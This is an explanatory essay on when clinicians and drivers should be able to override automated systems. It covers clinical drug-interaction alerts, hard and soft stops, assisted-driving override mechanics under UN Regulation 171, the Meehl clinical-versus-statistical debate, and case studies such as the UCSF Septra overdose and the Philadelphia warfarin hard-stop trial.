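# Overriding clinical alerts and assisted driving: when people should be able to overrule automated systems

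## Overriding an alert and taking over from assisted driving

Clinical decision support is software that uses fixed rules or a trained model to give clinicians warnings, predictions or recommendations about a specific patient. In assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise continuously. In both settings, the person can usually override the system, which means acting against what it advises or is doing while it runs. Doctors, drivers, manufacturers and regulators disagree about when overrides should be possible, how easy they should be and who should be responsible for the result.

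A typical medical override takes a few seconds. A family doctor orders tramadol, a painkiller, for a patient who already takes the antidepressant sertraline. An alert appears, warning that the two drugs together can cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction. The doctor knows the patient, plans a low dose and has explained which symptoms to watch for. She picks "will monitor as recommended" from a list, and the order goes through.

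On a country road, a driver comes up behind a cyclist and moves out towards the centre line without signalling. The car's camera detects a drift out of the lane, and the lane keeping system nudges the wheel back towards the cyclist. The driver steers against the nudge, overcomes the resistance, and passes with room to spare.

A medical order stays on hold while the doctor considers an alert, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres for every second the driver spends deciding whether to take over. The doctor also has years of training in the decision, while the driver has only a licence, which may be decades old. The patient bears the risk of the doctor's decision, whereas the driver shares the risk with passengers and other road users.

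### How an alert reaches the screen

An alert usually starts when a doctor enters an order and the software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and laboratory results. A rule-based system looks up the combination in a table that may list a severity grade for each pair of interacting drugs. A trained model instead produces a score, such as the estimated chance that a patient will develop sepsis. In either case, someone has to choose a threshold, the grade or score at which a warning appears. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

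The system then displays the warning, either unobtrusively at the edge of the screen or by interrupting the user. A soft stop is an alert the user can override, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action unless the user changes the order or someone else authorizes it. The doctor in the example met a soft stop, and the system logged her choice from the list as the reason for her override.

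Those logged reasons are weaker evidence than they look. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, providers typed their own explanation for only 3.6% of 496 overrides. For 43.9%, they chose "will monitor as recommended", which does not show whether the monitoring took place. Records from two Saudi hospitals are even less informative. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, users chose no reason for 37.7% of more than four million overridden alerts, and the most common menu choice was "physician approved override", which does not explain the override. Of the few free-text entries, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

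Override data, the records of who followed or rejected a system's output, when and why, are therefore fairly reliable about timing but much less reliable about reasons. The menus still show what kinds of justification clinicians think they have. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, lists common justifications, including that the patient has already tolerated the combination, that the benefit outweighs the risk, and that the warning is clinically irrelevant. Only the last is a criticism of the alert, since a doctor can accept that an interaction is real and still have a good reason to prescribe.

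### Warnings, brief interventions and continuous assistance

A medication alert warns the doctor but takes no action itself. Cars have similar warnings, such as a chime when the car leaves its lane. Other car systems, such as automatic emergency braking or the lane keeping nudge beside the cyclist, act by themselves for a moment in a dangerous situation. Continuous assistance steers or controls speed for minutes or hours at a stretch. It includes lane centring, which holds the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead.

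SAE, an engineering standards body, publishes the industry's standard classification, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Under it, a feature is driving automation only if it takes over part of the driving on a sustained basis, which excludes warnings and momentary interventions. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 1 the car assists with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. The level depends on which features are running, so a car can change levels during a trip.

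For overrides, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains in plain language for the public that, up to Level 2, you are driving whenever the features are engaged, "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upwards, you are not driving while the automated features are engaged. These descriptions concern the role the design assigns to the person. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it.

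### How a driver takes control back

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply them, gives the fullest public account of how overriding works. The United Nations (2025) has since circulated a notice of amendments, but this paragraph describes the 2024 text. Under these rules a system is either off or on. When on, it is either active, meaning it is helping to control the car, or in stand-by, meaning it is generating no control output. A driver override is a temporary intervention through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. The driver must also be able to switch the whole system off at any time, and it must be off at each new engine start so that the driver always has to turn it on deliberately.

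What an override cancels depends on which control the driver touches, and on the make of the car.

Turning the wheel overrides the car's steering. UNECE caps the force this may take at 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. It also lets manufacturers keep the assistance on during small corrections, such as steering around a pothole. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, tested how four makers' systems respond when the driver steers gently from one side of the lane to the other. The institute's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that the Ford and Nissan systems kept assisting while the driver chose the position in the lane, and the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped centring the car. The Tesla driver then had to reactivate the system. The GM system could resume by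 itself, sometimes after a lag, once the car was in the middle of the lane and the driver had stopped steering.

Steering by hand does not always turn the whole system off. According to GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation*, written for service technicians, steering by hand to change lanes does not disengage Super Cruise. The system waits while the driver steers, and a light bar on the wheel pulses blue. In a Tesla, steering by hand cancels the automatic steering, but cruise control may stay on. *Autosteer*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual, says that cruise control stays on if the driver has chosen to activate Autosteer with a double click, and cancels if the choice was a single click. When a driver swerves around debris, a setting chosen months earlier may therefore determine whether cruise control stays on. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of the four makes and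 found that they tended to believe their systems stayed on through a small steering correction, whether or not their own car worked that way.

Braking generally cancels more. Under the UN rules, braking harder than the system does overrides its speed control, which must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. In GM's cars, pressing the brake pedal disengages Super Cruise and, according to GMC's *Super Cruise*, also turns off adaptive cruise control. Ford tells owners that braking puts BlueCruise, its hands-free system, in standby while adaptive cruise control and lane keeping "remain on". As the UN rules use the word, a feature can be "on" while doing nothing, so an owner could easily think from Ford's wording that the car is giving more help than it is.

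Of the driver's controls, the accelerator cancels the least assistance. Pressing it makes the car go faster than the system would, and the system resumes control of the speed when the driver releases it. But pressing it can also remove a protection. According to the Tesla manual, Autosteer limits the car to 45 mph where it cannot detect the speed limit. The driver can accelerate past that, but the car will not brake for detected obstacles while the pedal is pressed.

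Drivers can also use buttons and menus. Pressing a button on the steering wheel immediately ends Super Cruise or Autosteer. Ford has separate buttons for speed and steering, and a screen setting that disables hands-free lane centring. Using that setting before a trip is switching the system off in advance, rather than overriding it in a particular situation. When an input turns off only speed control or only steering control, the car drops from Level 2 to Level 1. The driver is then responsible for that task again, but may not notice which one it is.

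A car also has to distinguish a deliberate override from an accidental one. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* describes how GM intentionally made secondary overrides through the wheel and pedals harder to trigger, so that a knocked pedal, a bumped steering wheel or a pothole is not mistaken for a driver taking control. As with alerts, the threshold can be too low, so that the assistance drops out when the driver didn't intend it to, or too high, so that a driver who means to take over struggles to do so.

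The car can also initiate disengagement, the end of automated control. BlueCruise may disengage because lane markings disappear, the lane is too narrow, or the sun is at a bad angle. If a driver looks away at speeds above 10 km/h, the UN rules give the car at most five seconds to issue a request to look back. If the driver ignores that request and the stronger warnings that follow, the car must begin bringing itself to a stop no later than about 18 seconds after the driver looked away.

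### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for what goes wrong between people and automation come from a 1997 research review by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people left working around it, which Parasuraman and Riley think can lead to both misuse and disuse.

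*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Later writers often call over-reliance automation bias, which means following an automated output, or missing what it misses, despite contrary evidence. UNECE raises this concern in the preamble to its driving rules, observing that people trust better systems more and so, over time, supervise them less.

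Overriding an automated system is not in itself disuse. The driver beside the cyclist was right to override the system. The doctor's click would be disuse if she had dismissed the alert without reading it, as she had the previous forty, but it would look the same on the screen if she had read it. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they attribute to designers who set the alert threshold without considering how common the problem is.

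### Why a good alert can be wrong most of the time

*Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose that 1% of medication orders contain a certain serious problem. An alert has a sensitivity of 90%, so it fires on 90% of the orders that have the problem, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays silent on 95% of those that do not. Out of 10,000 orders:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
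| Problem present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Most alerts are false even though the test is reasonably accurate, because sound orders outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of orders had the problem, two-thirds of the alerts would be correct.

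A perfect doctor would override 495 of these 585 alerts, or 85%. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have an override rate of 100%, only 15 points higher, and would let through all 90 of the dangerous orders the alert had caught. So when *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92% for one hospital, we can't tell from that number alone whether careful doctors were overriding a poor alert or careless doctors were overriding a decent one. The perfect doctor might reasonably override more than 85%, since some true alerts concern risks worth taking.

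Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but means the alert misses more problems. If its specificity rose to 99% and its sensitivity fell to 70%, false alarms would drop from 495 to 99, and missed problems would rise from 10 to 30.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts, including valid ones, after exposure to many of little value. It is hard to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure of it, which was a count of alerts. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, and three reported how many overrides were appropriate, meaning that reviewers using stated criteria found them clinically justified. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across alert types. If clinicians dismiss all types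 at a similar rate, fatigue is a plausible cause, whereas rates that vary by type suggest that clinicians are still reading the alerts and may be misjudging some. They would measure fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. That definition seems sensible, but they say nobody has validated it yet.

### When permission lowers expected harm

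Whether to allow overrides depends on both how often they are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does, because wrongly overriding a system may do more or less harm than wrongly following it. A simple calculation combines these factors.

*Illustration, again with invented figures.* Let *q* be the share of attempted overrides that are right, *d* the harm of blocking a right one, and *h* the harm of allowing a wrong one. If a hospital or carmaker allows the override, the expected harm per attempt is (1 − *q*)*h*. If it blocks the override, the expected harm is *qd*. Permission does less harm when

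(1 − *q*)*h* < *qd*, which rearranges to *q* > *h*/(*h* + *d*).

If a wrong override does as much harm (*h*) as blocking a right one (*d*), allowing overrides does less harm than blocking them when more than half are right. If *h* is nine times *d*, more than 90% must be right.

If wrong overrides are nine times as harmful, the two doctors from the previous illustration fall on opposite sides of that bar. The doctor who overrides only the false alerts has a *q* of 100%. The one who overrides everything is right 495 times out of 585, so that doctor's *q* is 85%. The formula therefore favours permission for the first doctor and a hard stop for the second, although their override rates are similar.

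*d* depends on the time available, and here medicine and driving differ. If a hard stop means a ten-minute wait for a pharmacist's approval, blocking a sound order may do little harm, and even a good record of overrides might not justify allowing them all. The same wait during a resuscitation could be fatal. A driver steering away from something the camera has missed has perhaps one second to act and can't consult anyone, so *d* may be as large as *h*, and the threshold for allowing an override falls towards one half.

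The formula treats *q*, *d* and *h* as fixed averages. But *q* depends partly on the rule, since having to type a reason may discourage careless overrides more than careful ones. An average can also hide a rare catastrophe among many trivial errors.

The formula also leaves out rights, accountability and learning. A patient may understand a drug interaction and accept the risk in order to relieve pain, but a pedestrian has not agreed to any risk from a car. UNECE keeps the driver responsible throughout, which makes sense only if the driver can intervene, and the formula doesn't cover who should answer for the harm when a system has blocked the person in charge. If a hospital lets doctors override an alert, it can later check how their patients fared and perhaps discover that the rule was a bad one. It can't get those results if it blocks every such order.

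Effects on attention may be the hardest to quantify. In the IIHS survey, owners whose cars allow shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a truck and trailer that was close to the lane line, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. IIHS suggests one possible reason, that people become reluctant to intervene when they have to switch the system back on after every touch of the wheel. The owners had chosen their own cars and were responding to videos in an online questionnaire, so the results don't prove that shared steering changes behaviour on the road. If the effect is real, though, the ease of overriding the system affects whether the driver is ready to do so, and *q*, *d* and *h* cannot capture that.

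## The case for giving the clinician or driver the last word

The formula for expected harm leaves the choice to a hospital or carmaker. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, thinks the person at the bedside should decide. Medical associations largely agree, at least when that person is a doctor, and many drivers want the final say over their cars.

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described the kind of case that supporters of clinician overrides have in mind. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids straight away. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told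 him to give the fluid anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The alert may have been correct, since a patient can have sepsis and still be someone who should not be given a lot of fluid. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert.

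### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic version of this argument in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation, however well it has worked for other professors, because it has no term for broken legs. The example is convincing because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that a broken leg keeps people at home.

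Hart's catheter comes close to that standard. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies medical algorithms, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* gives the patient's skin tone, demeanour and breath odour as further examples. Nurses also know which other patients need them. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told the union's magazine that following up false alerts could take close to an hour he would rather spend with sicker patients (Hwang, 2024, *Risky Business*).

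Meehl's broken-leg example was a concession, though, in a book that mostly defended the equation. People can also believe they have found an exception like the broken leg when there isn't one.

In this invented example, an equation makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. In 20 of its 100 errors, someone on the spot could see a decisive fact that the equation lacks. A person who overrides only those 20 raises the score to 920. If the same person also overrides 49 ordinary cases that merely feel unusual, and the equation was right in about 45 of them and wrong in 4, the score falls to 879, below the equation's own 900. Overriding about 24 such ordinary cases is enough to cancel the gain from the 20 justified overrides.

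So local knowledge supports overriding only when the person can tell a real exception from an imagined one. Hart could point to a catheter, but many judgments nurses defend are harder to check, such as a feeling that something is wrong with a patient. There is some evidence that these feelings are informative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Concern, a Columbia University model that tracks how often nurses check on a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off". Early results suggested that it could warn of deterioration 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. That is good evidence that nurses notice things early, but it doesn't show who is usually right when a nurse and an alert disagree.

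Once a hospital knows about an exception that its software misses, it can add a rule for it. For instance, a sepsis protocol could check whether a patient is on dialysis before recommending fluids. Defenders of overrides can fairly answer that the next exception will be one the software doesn't yet cover.

### What the nurses' union asks for

National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) claims a right to override AI "when doing so is clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or discharge". The wording leaves open who decides what was appropriate. Nurses could still be disciplined or fired if their employer makes that decision afterwards, while letting nurses decide for themselves would protect almost every override.

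An alert indicated that a leukaemia patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, had sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. She was sure the alert was wrong, but she believed that she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infecting him, and the test was negative, though one false alarm does not show that the alert is a bad one. UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It says that the protocol is a recommendation and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only when they blatantly breach standards of care.

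Two union surveys suggest that others have had experiences like Beebe's. In the first, from 2023, 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. Half said their employer used software to score acuity, meaning how ill patients are and how much nursing they need. Of those nurses, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to predict outcomes or complications, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their judgment. Among those whose hospitals used devices that recorded images and sound to assess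 things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result. Hwang repeats the 29% as though it applied to AI software in general.

In its announcement of the 2024 results, the union did not say how it recruited respondents or how many people ignored the survey. The respondents amount to about 1% of the nearly 225,000 nurses that Castillo, the union's executive director, told the US Senate it represented. Nurses who were fed up with the software were probably more likely to reply, and the union was campaigning against it at the time. The surveys are decent evidence that some hospitals deny nurses the last word, but they don't reliably show how many do. A mismatch between a nurse's judgment and a score also doesn't show which was wrong.

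The union has had some success. At Keck Medicine of USC, Hwang reports, nurses were preparing to picket over new acuity software when managers said in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. The union has also endorsed the proposed federal Right to Override Act, and its California affiliate sponsored AB 1979, a state law on AI and clinical judgment.

### Answering for the outcome

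Doctors' organizations put more weight on responsibility. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. It therefore calls for a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review AI outputs and keep final authority over them. Requiring nurses to get a doctor's permission to override an alert would give them less power than the nurses' union demands, but would roughly match the World Medical Association's position.

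Both positions are based on the argument that it's unfair to blame people for decisions they could not change. The union worries that nurses could lose their licences over a model's errors while hospitals and software companies refuse to accept liability.

This argument is strong for a power to refuse but weaker for a power to act. If Hart would have had to answer for flooding a patient's lungs, he had to be free not to do it. He didn't need the power to prescribe dopamine, which he left to the doctor. Likewise, a hard stop on a lethal dose doesn't impose a treatment that the doctor would then have to answer for.

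Doctors are also held responsible for treatment they fail to give. If a hard stop keeps a doctor from giving a drug and the patient deteriorates without it, the family will want to know why nobody gave it. Accountability is therefore a reason to oppose some hard stops, although letting a colleague quickly authorize the order may solve the problem as well as an unlimited override would.

A hospital could also restore fairness by shifting blame away from the doctor instead of giving the doctor the final say. The American Medical Association moved toward this approach in October 2026 with a framework for AI that performs clinical tasks. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that standard, a doctor with little control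 would bear little of the blame.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association's delegates went further in November, voting to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to follow an AI recommendation. Under the accountability argument, doctors deserve the last word because they answer for the result, so they weaken their claim by asking not to answer for it when they overrule the software. A narrower law that only stopped courts from treating disagreement with software as negligence in itself would avoid this problem.

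### What clinicians owe each patient

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, says in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that patients deserve decisions guided by "a physician who understands their individual needs". Castillo told the Senate that patients are unique and that health care consists of non-routine situations.

This could be read as a claim that we can infer nothing about an individual from statistics about groups. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl answered that if we could infer nothing from the groups people belong to, we could not predict anything. A nurse who says a patient "looks septic" is also drawing on what happened to earlier patients.

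The better argument for letting doctors override alerts rests on what the patient wants. A table of drug interactions doesn't show whether this patient would rather accept a small risk of serotonin syndrome or stay in pain. A framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, circumstances and preferences. On this argument, though, the right to override belongs to the patient. It justifies overriding an alert to carry out an informed patient's choice, but not just because the doctor prefers the drug he has always prescribed.

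Even if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, a more accurate diagnosis would not settle which risks a patient wants to run. TechTarget reports a 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, which predicts that AI alone will probably do better than doctors at cognitive tasks, whether or not those doctors use AI. Its writers include a health company's chief executive and the founder of a venture capital firm. But software could also ask patients which risks they want to run, so the argument from patients' preferences supports the patient's say more strongly than the doctor's.

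### Faults that compliance would hide

Letting clinicians override alerts can help a hospital find errors in its software, because each override gives someone a case to look into. Suppose a hospital gives antibiotics to every patient its software flags for sepsis, and most of them recover. Their records will show a flag, a treatment and a recovery whether or not they had sepsis, so staff may not notice that the software is flagging the wrong people.

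In 2023, UC Davis began testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses spotted the sickest patients much faster. The hospital kept its existing monitors running during the test, and after about a year it decided against the device because it saw no clear advantage. If the nurses had waited for the sensor before acting, it would have been much harder to see that the sensor was slower than they were.

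But an override shows only that someone disagreed. Nobody will ever know what the fluids would have done to Hart's patient, whereas Beebe complied with her alert and a test result showed it was false. Overrides can expose faults only if staff record a proper reason and somebody follows up the patient. The World Medical Association wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions, but hospitals can learn little from a log full of entries like "CCCC".

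### The driver's version

At roadworks, a driver can see that the cones lead one way and the old lane markings another. An assistance system may miss the difference and steer towards the markings. It may also read a speed limit meant for a side road, or mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake with a lorry close behind. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) urges drivers to keep these systems on, but accepts that faded markings, roadworks and winding roads can trigger needless warnings and corrections. It also cites Australasian safety tests in which some cars steered abruptly and were hard to override.

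The argument from accountability fits assisted driving well, because the car is physically doing something that the driver may not want and will have to answer for. Steering against a mistaken nudge refuses the car's action, but pressing the accelerator to exceed a speed cap is an action of the driver's own and needs a separate justification. The argument from individual judgment hardly applies, because other road users mostly want drivers to be predictable.

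Local knowledge is also harder to test while driving. Hart's dispute ended when a doctor came over, but a driver has no time to get a second opinion. For the first half-second, the driver also can't feel whether the car is braking for nothing or for a pedestrian they haven't seen.

### When a wrong block is permanent

Defenders of giving the clinician or driver the last word can fairly object that the broken-leg arithmetic counted every error equally. If blocking a real exception does ten times as much harm as a needless override, then the 20 real exceptions count as much as 200 needless overrides. In a hospital the difference could be larger still, because a patient may die waiting for a drug, and correcting the software later won't undo that.

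Supporters of giving clinicians the last word can point to the harm physicians report when insurers require approval before treatment. In the American Medical Association's *AMA Survey* (2026), 26% of 1,000 practising physicians said this process had led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death. The figure is based on physicians' own reports, the association campaigns against the process, and the question was about insurers' approvals in general rather than software. Still, the responses suggest that an appeal can come too late to prevent harm.

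A wrong override can be just as permanent, because nobody can reverse a fatal injection. That is a reason to let anyone stop a treatment at once but require a second person before someone starts a dangerous one. Such a rule would have given Hart all the power he needed. But on a night shift in a small hospital, the second person may not arrive in time.

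## The case for limiting what people can override

Supporters of limits on overriding start with the rest of Meehl's book. Meehl collected between 16 and 20 studies in which a person and a formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a trainee would pass, a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover from psychosis. He called it clinical prediction when someone weighs the evidence in their head, and statistical prediction when a formula combines it by fixed rules, so that anyone who applies the formula gets the same answer. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the person or better.

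By 2000 there were many more comparisons, and William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of them, on health and human behaviour, in a meta-analysis. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the clinicians' share at "not more than 5 percent", slightly below Grove's range. The average margin is modest, but the formula is preferable even when the two are about equally accurate, because it costs less to run and isn't affected by fatigue.

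These studies don't directly test overrides, though, because they compare a person working alone with a formula working alone. A doctor who sees an alert already has the software's answer and may depart from it only in the odd broken-leg case. The formulas also have a weaker record in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". There was generally a trade-off between missing fewer sick patients and correctly clearing more healthy ones, and no rule did better than clinical judgment at both in any comparison.

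Meehl's evidence makes it hard to assume that the clinician knows best, but it is far from enough to justify stopping clinicians from overriding the system. The case for limits is much stronger when the person has made a slip, such as entering the wrong unit or pressing the wrong pedal, because nobody would defend the action once they noticed it.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, routinely took the antibiotic Septra to prevent infections. In July 2013 he was admitted to hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a physician there, described Garcia's stay in a book and a five-part series, *The Overdose* (2015).

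Jenny Lucca, a doctor in training, ordered 5 mg of Septra per kilogram, which the software multiplied by Pablo's weight to get 193 mg. According to an excerpt of Wachter's account on the blog Isegoria, the pharmacist saw that the standard tablet was 160 mg. Hospital policy did not let him approve a difference of more than 5%, so he texted Lucca and asked her to enter 160 mg.

She typed 160, but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied by the patient's weight again. A dose of 193 mg at 5 mg/kg implies a weight of 38.6 kg, so 160 mg/kg comes to 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets instead of one.

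Lucca got an alert about the overdose and clicked out of it, and so did the pharmacist. This looks less careless given how many alerts they saw. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, says that UCSF's doctors got 30,000 a month and its pharmacists got 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. Even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set one off, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book.

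The order then went to the hospital's $7 million pill-packing robot, which packed the 38½ tablets as a single dose. Rough Type, a technology blog, argues that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong at this point.

GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts that the ward nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed the dose because it checked the pills against the order, which contained the mistake. Levitt wondered whether Pablo was in some kind of research programme, and gave him the pills. Just after midnight he complained of numbness and tingling all over his body, but he survived.

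The Hospitalist attributes the chain of errors to everyone trusting the electronic record. That explains the nurse's error better than those of the doctor and the pharmacist, who trusted the software's dose but dismissed its warnings about it.

A hard stop could have blocked Pablo's order when Lucca entered it. For example, the hospital's software could have refused any single dose above ten tablets, or 1,600 mg. Pablo's order was nearly four times that, and few other patients would ever have come near the limit. But a fixed limit would still miss some errors of this kind. For a baby weighing 4 kg, the same mistake would give a dose of 640 mg, which is below the limit but 32 times the intended 20 mg. A limit per kilogram would catch both errors, since Lucca entered 160 mg/kg after starting with 5 mg/kg.

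UCSF already had one strict limit, the 5% rule. It stopped the pharmacist from approving a dose that differed from the tablet size by 33 mg, so the order went back to Lucca, who made the error when she retyped it. No comparable rule stopped an order that was 6,000 mg too high, so the overdose is a good argument for blocking enormous doses, even though it began with a block on a trivial difference.

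Insulin orders can go wrong in a similar way. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a near miss in which a doctor who wasn't used to ordering insulin mistook "U-100", a concentration, for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy's software had no dose limits for insulin and did not prompt the pharmacist to review the order.

### Testing a block on prescribing

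The best-known trial of a block involved the same antibiotic. Septra is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to a new alert or to standard practice.

When a clinician in the first group tried to prescribe the two drugs together, the software blocked the order. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* (International Business Times) explains that the clinician could continue only by calling the pharmacy, so the researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop. The control group received standard practice, which *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (doctorrw, 2010) describes as a call from the pharmacist to express concern.

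Strom's team defined the desired response to an alert as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded that way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the blocked group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it.

It is unclear whether those patients were harmed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none were. Strom said the block "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The two accounts may differ only over whether a delay counts as harm.

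If the blocked group had behaved like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. By this rough calculation, the block changed about 85 orders and caused four known delays. On these figures, it did more good than harm unless the average delay was over 21 times as harmful as the average order for both drugs, a question the trial leaves open.

It might have been. Most patients who take the two drugs together for a few days won't have a serious bleed, while an untreated clot or infection can kill. The main result measured prescribing rather than bleeding, and a doctor who reordered the drug after eleven minutes would have counted as a success. Global Family Doctor's *Unintended effects of a computerized alert to prevent drug interactions* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such measures need formal evaluation and monitoring for unintended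 consequences. A hospital that switched on the same block without monitoring it might never have noticed the four patients.

Other studies of hard stops look more favourable. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 of them. Process measures, such as whether doctors ordered the recommended test, and outcomes each improved in roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that reported them. The evidence on patients' health is weaker. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that half of the studies focusing on it found a benefit, including fewer deep vein clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic-type drug reactions.

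Only four of the studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how many patients suffered adverse events, so they can't show that blocking an order is safer than warning about it.

Some clinicians also found ways around the blocks. Of ten studies that covered users' experience, three reported poor acceptance. In one, doctors reported avoiding a note template in which a hard stop required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to avoid triggering the block. That may be worse than dismissing an alert, because a false value stays in the record and misleads the next reader. Hospitals had more success when they involved users and quickly revised the design in response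 to complaints. In one study, the researchers attributed the hard stop's good reception to how rarely it appeared.

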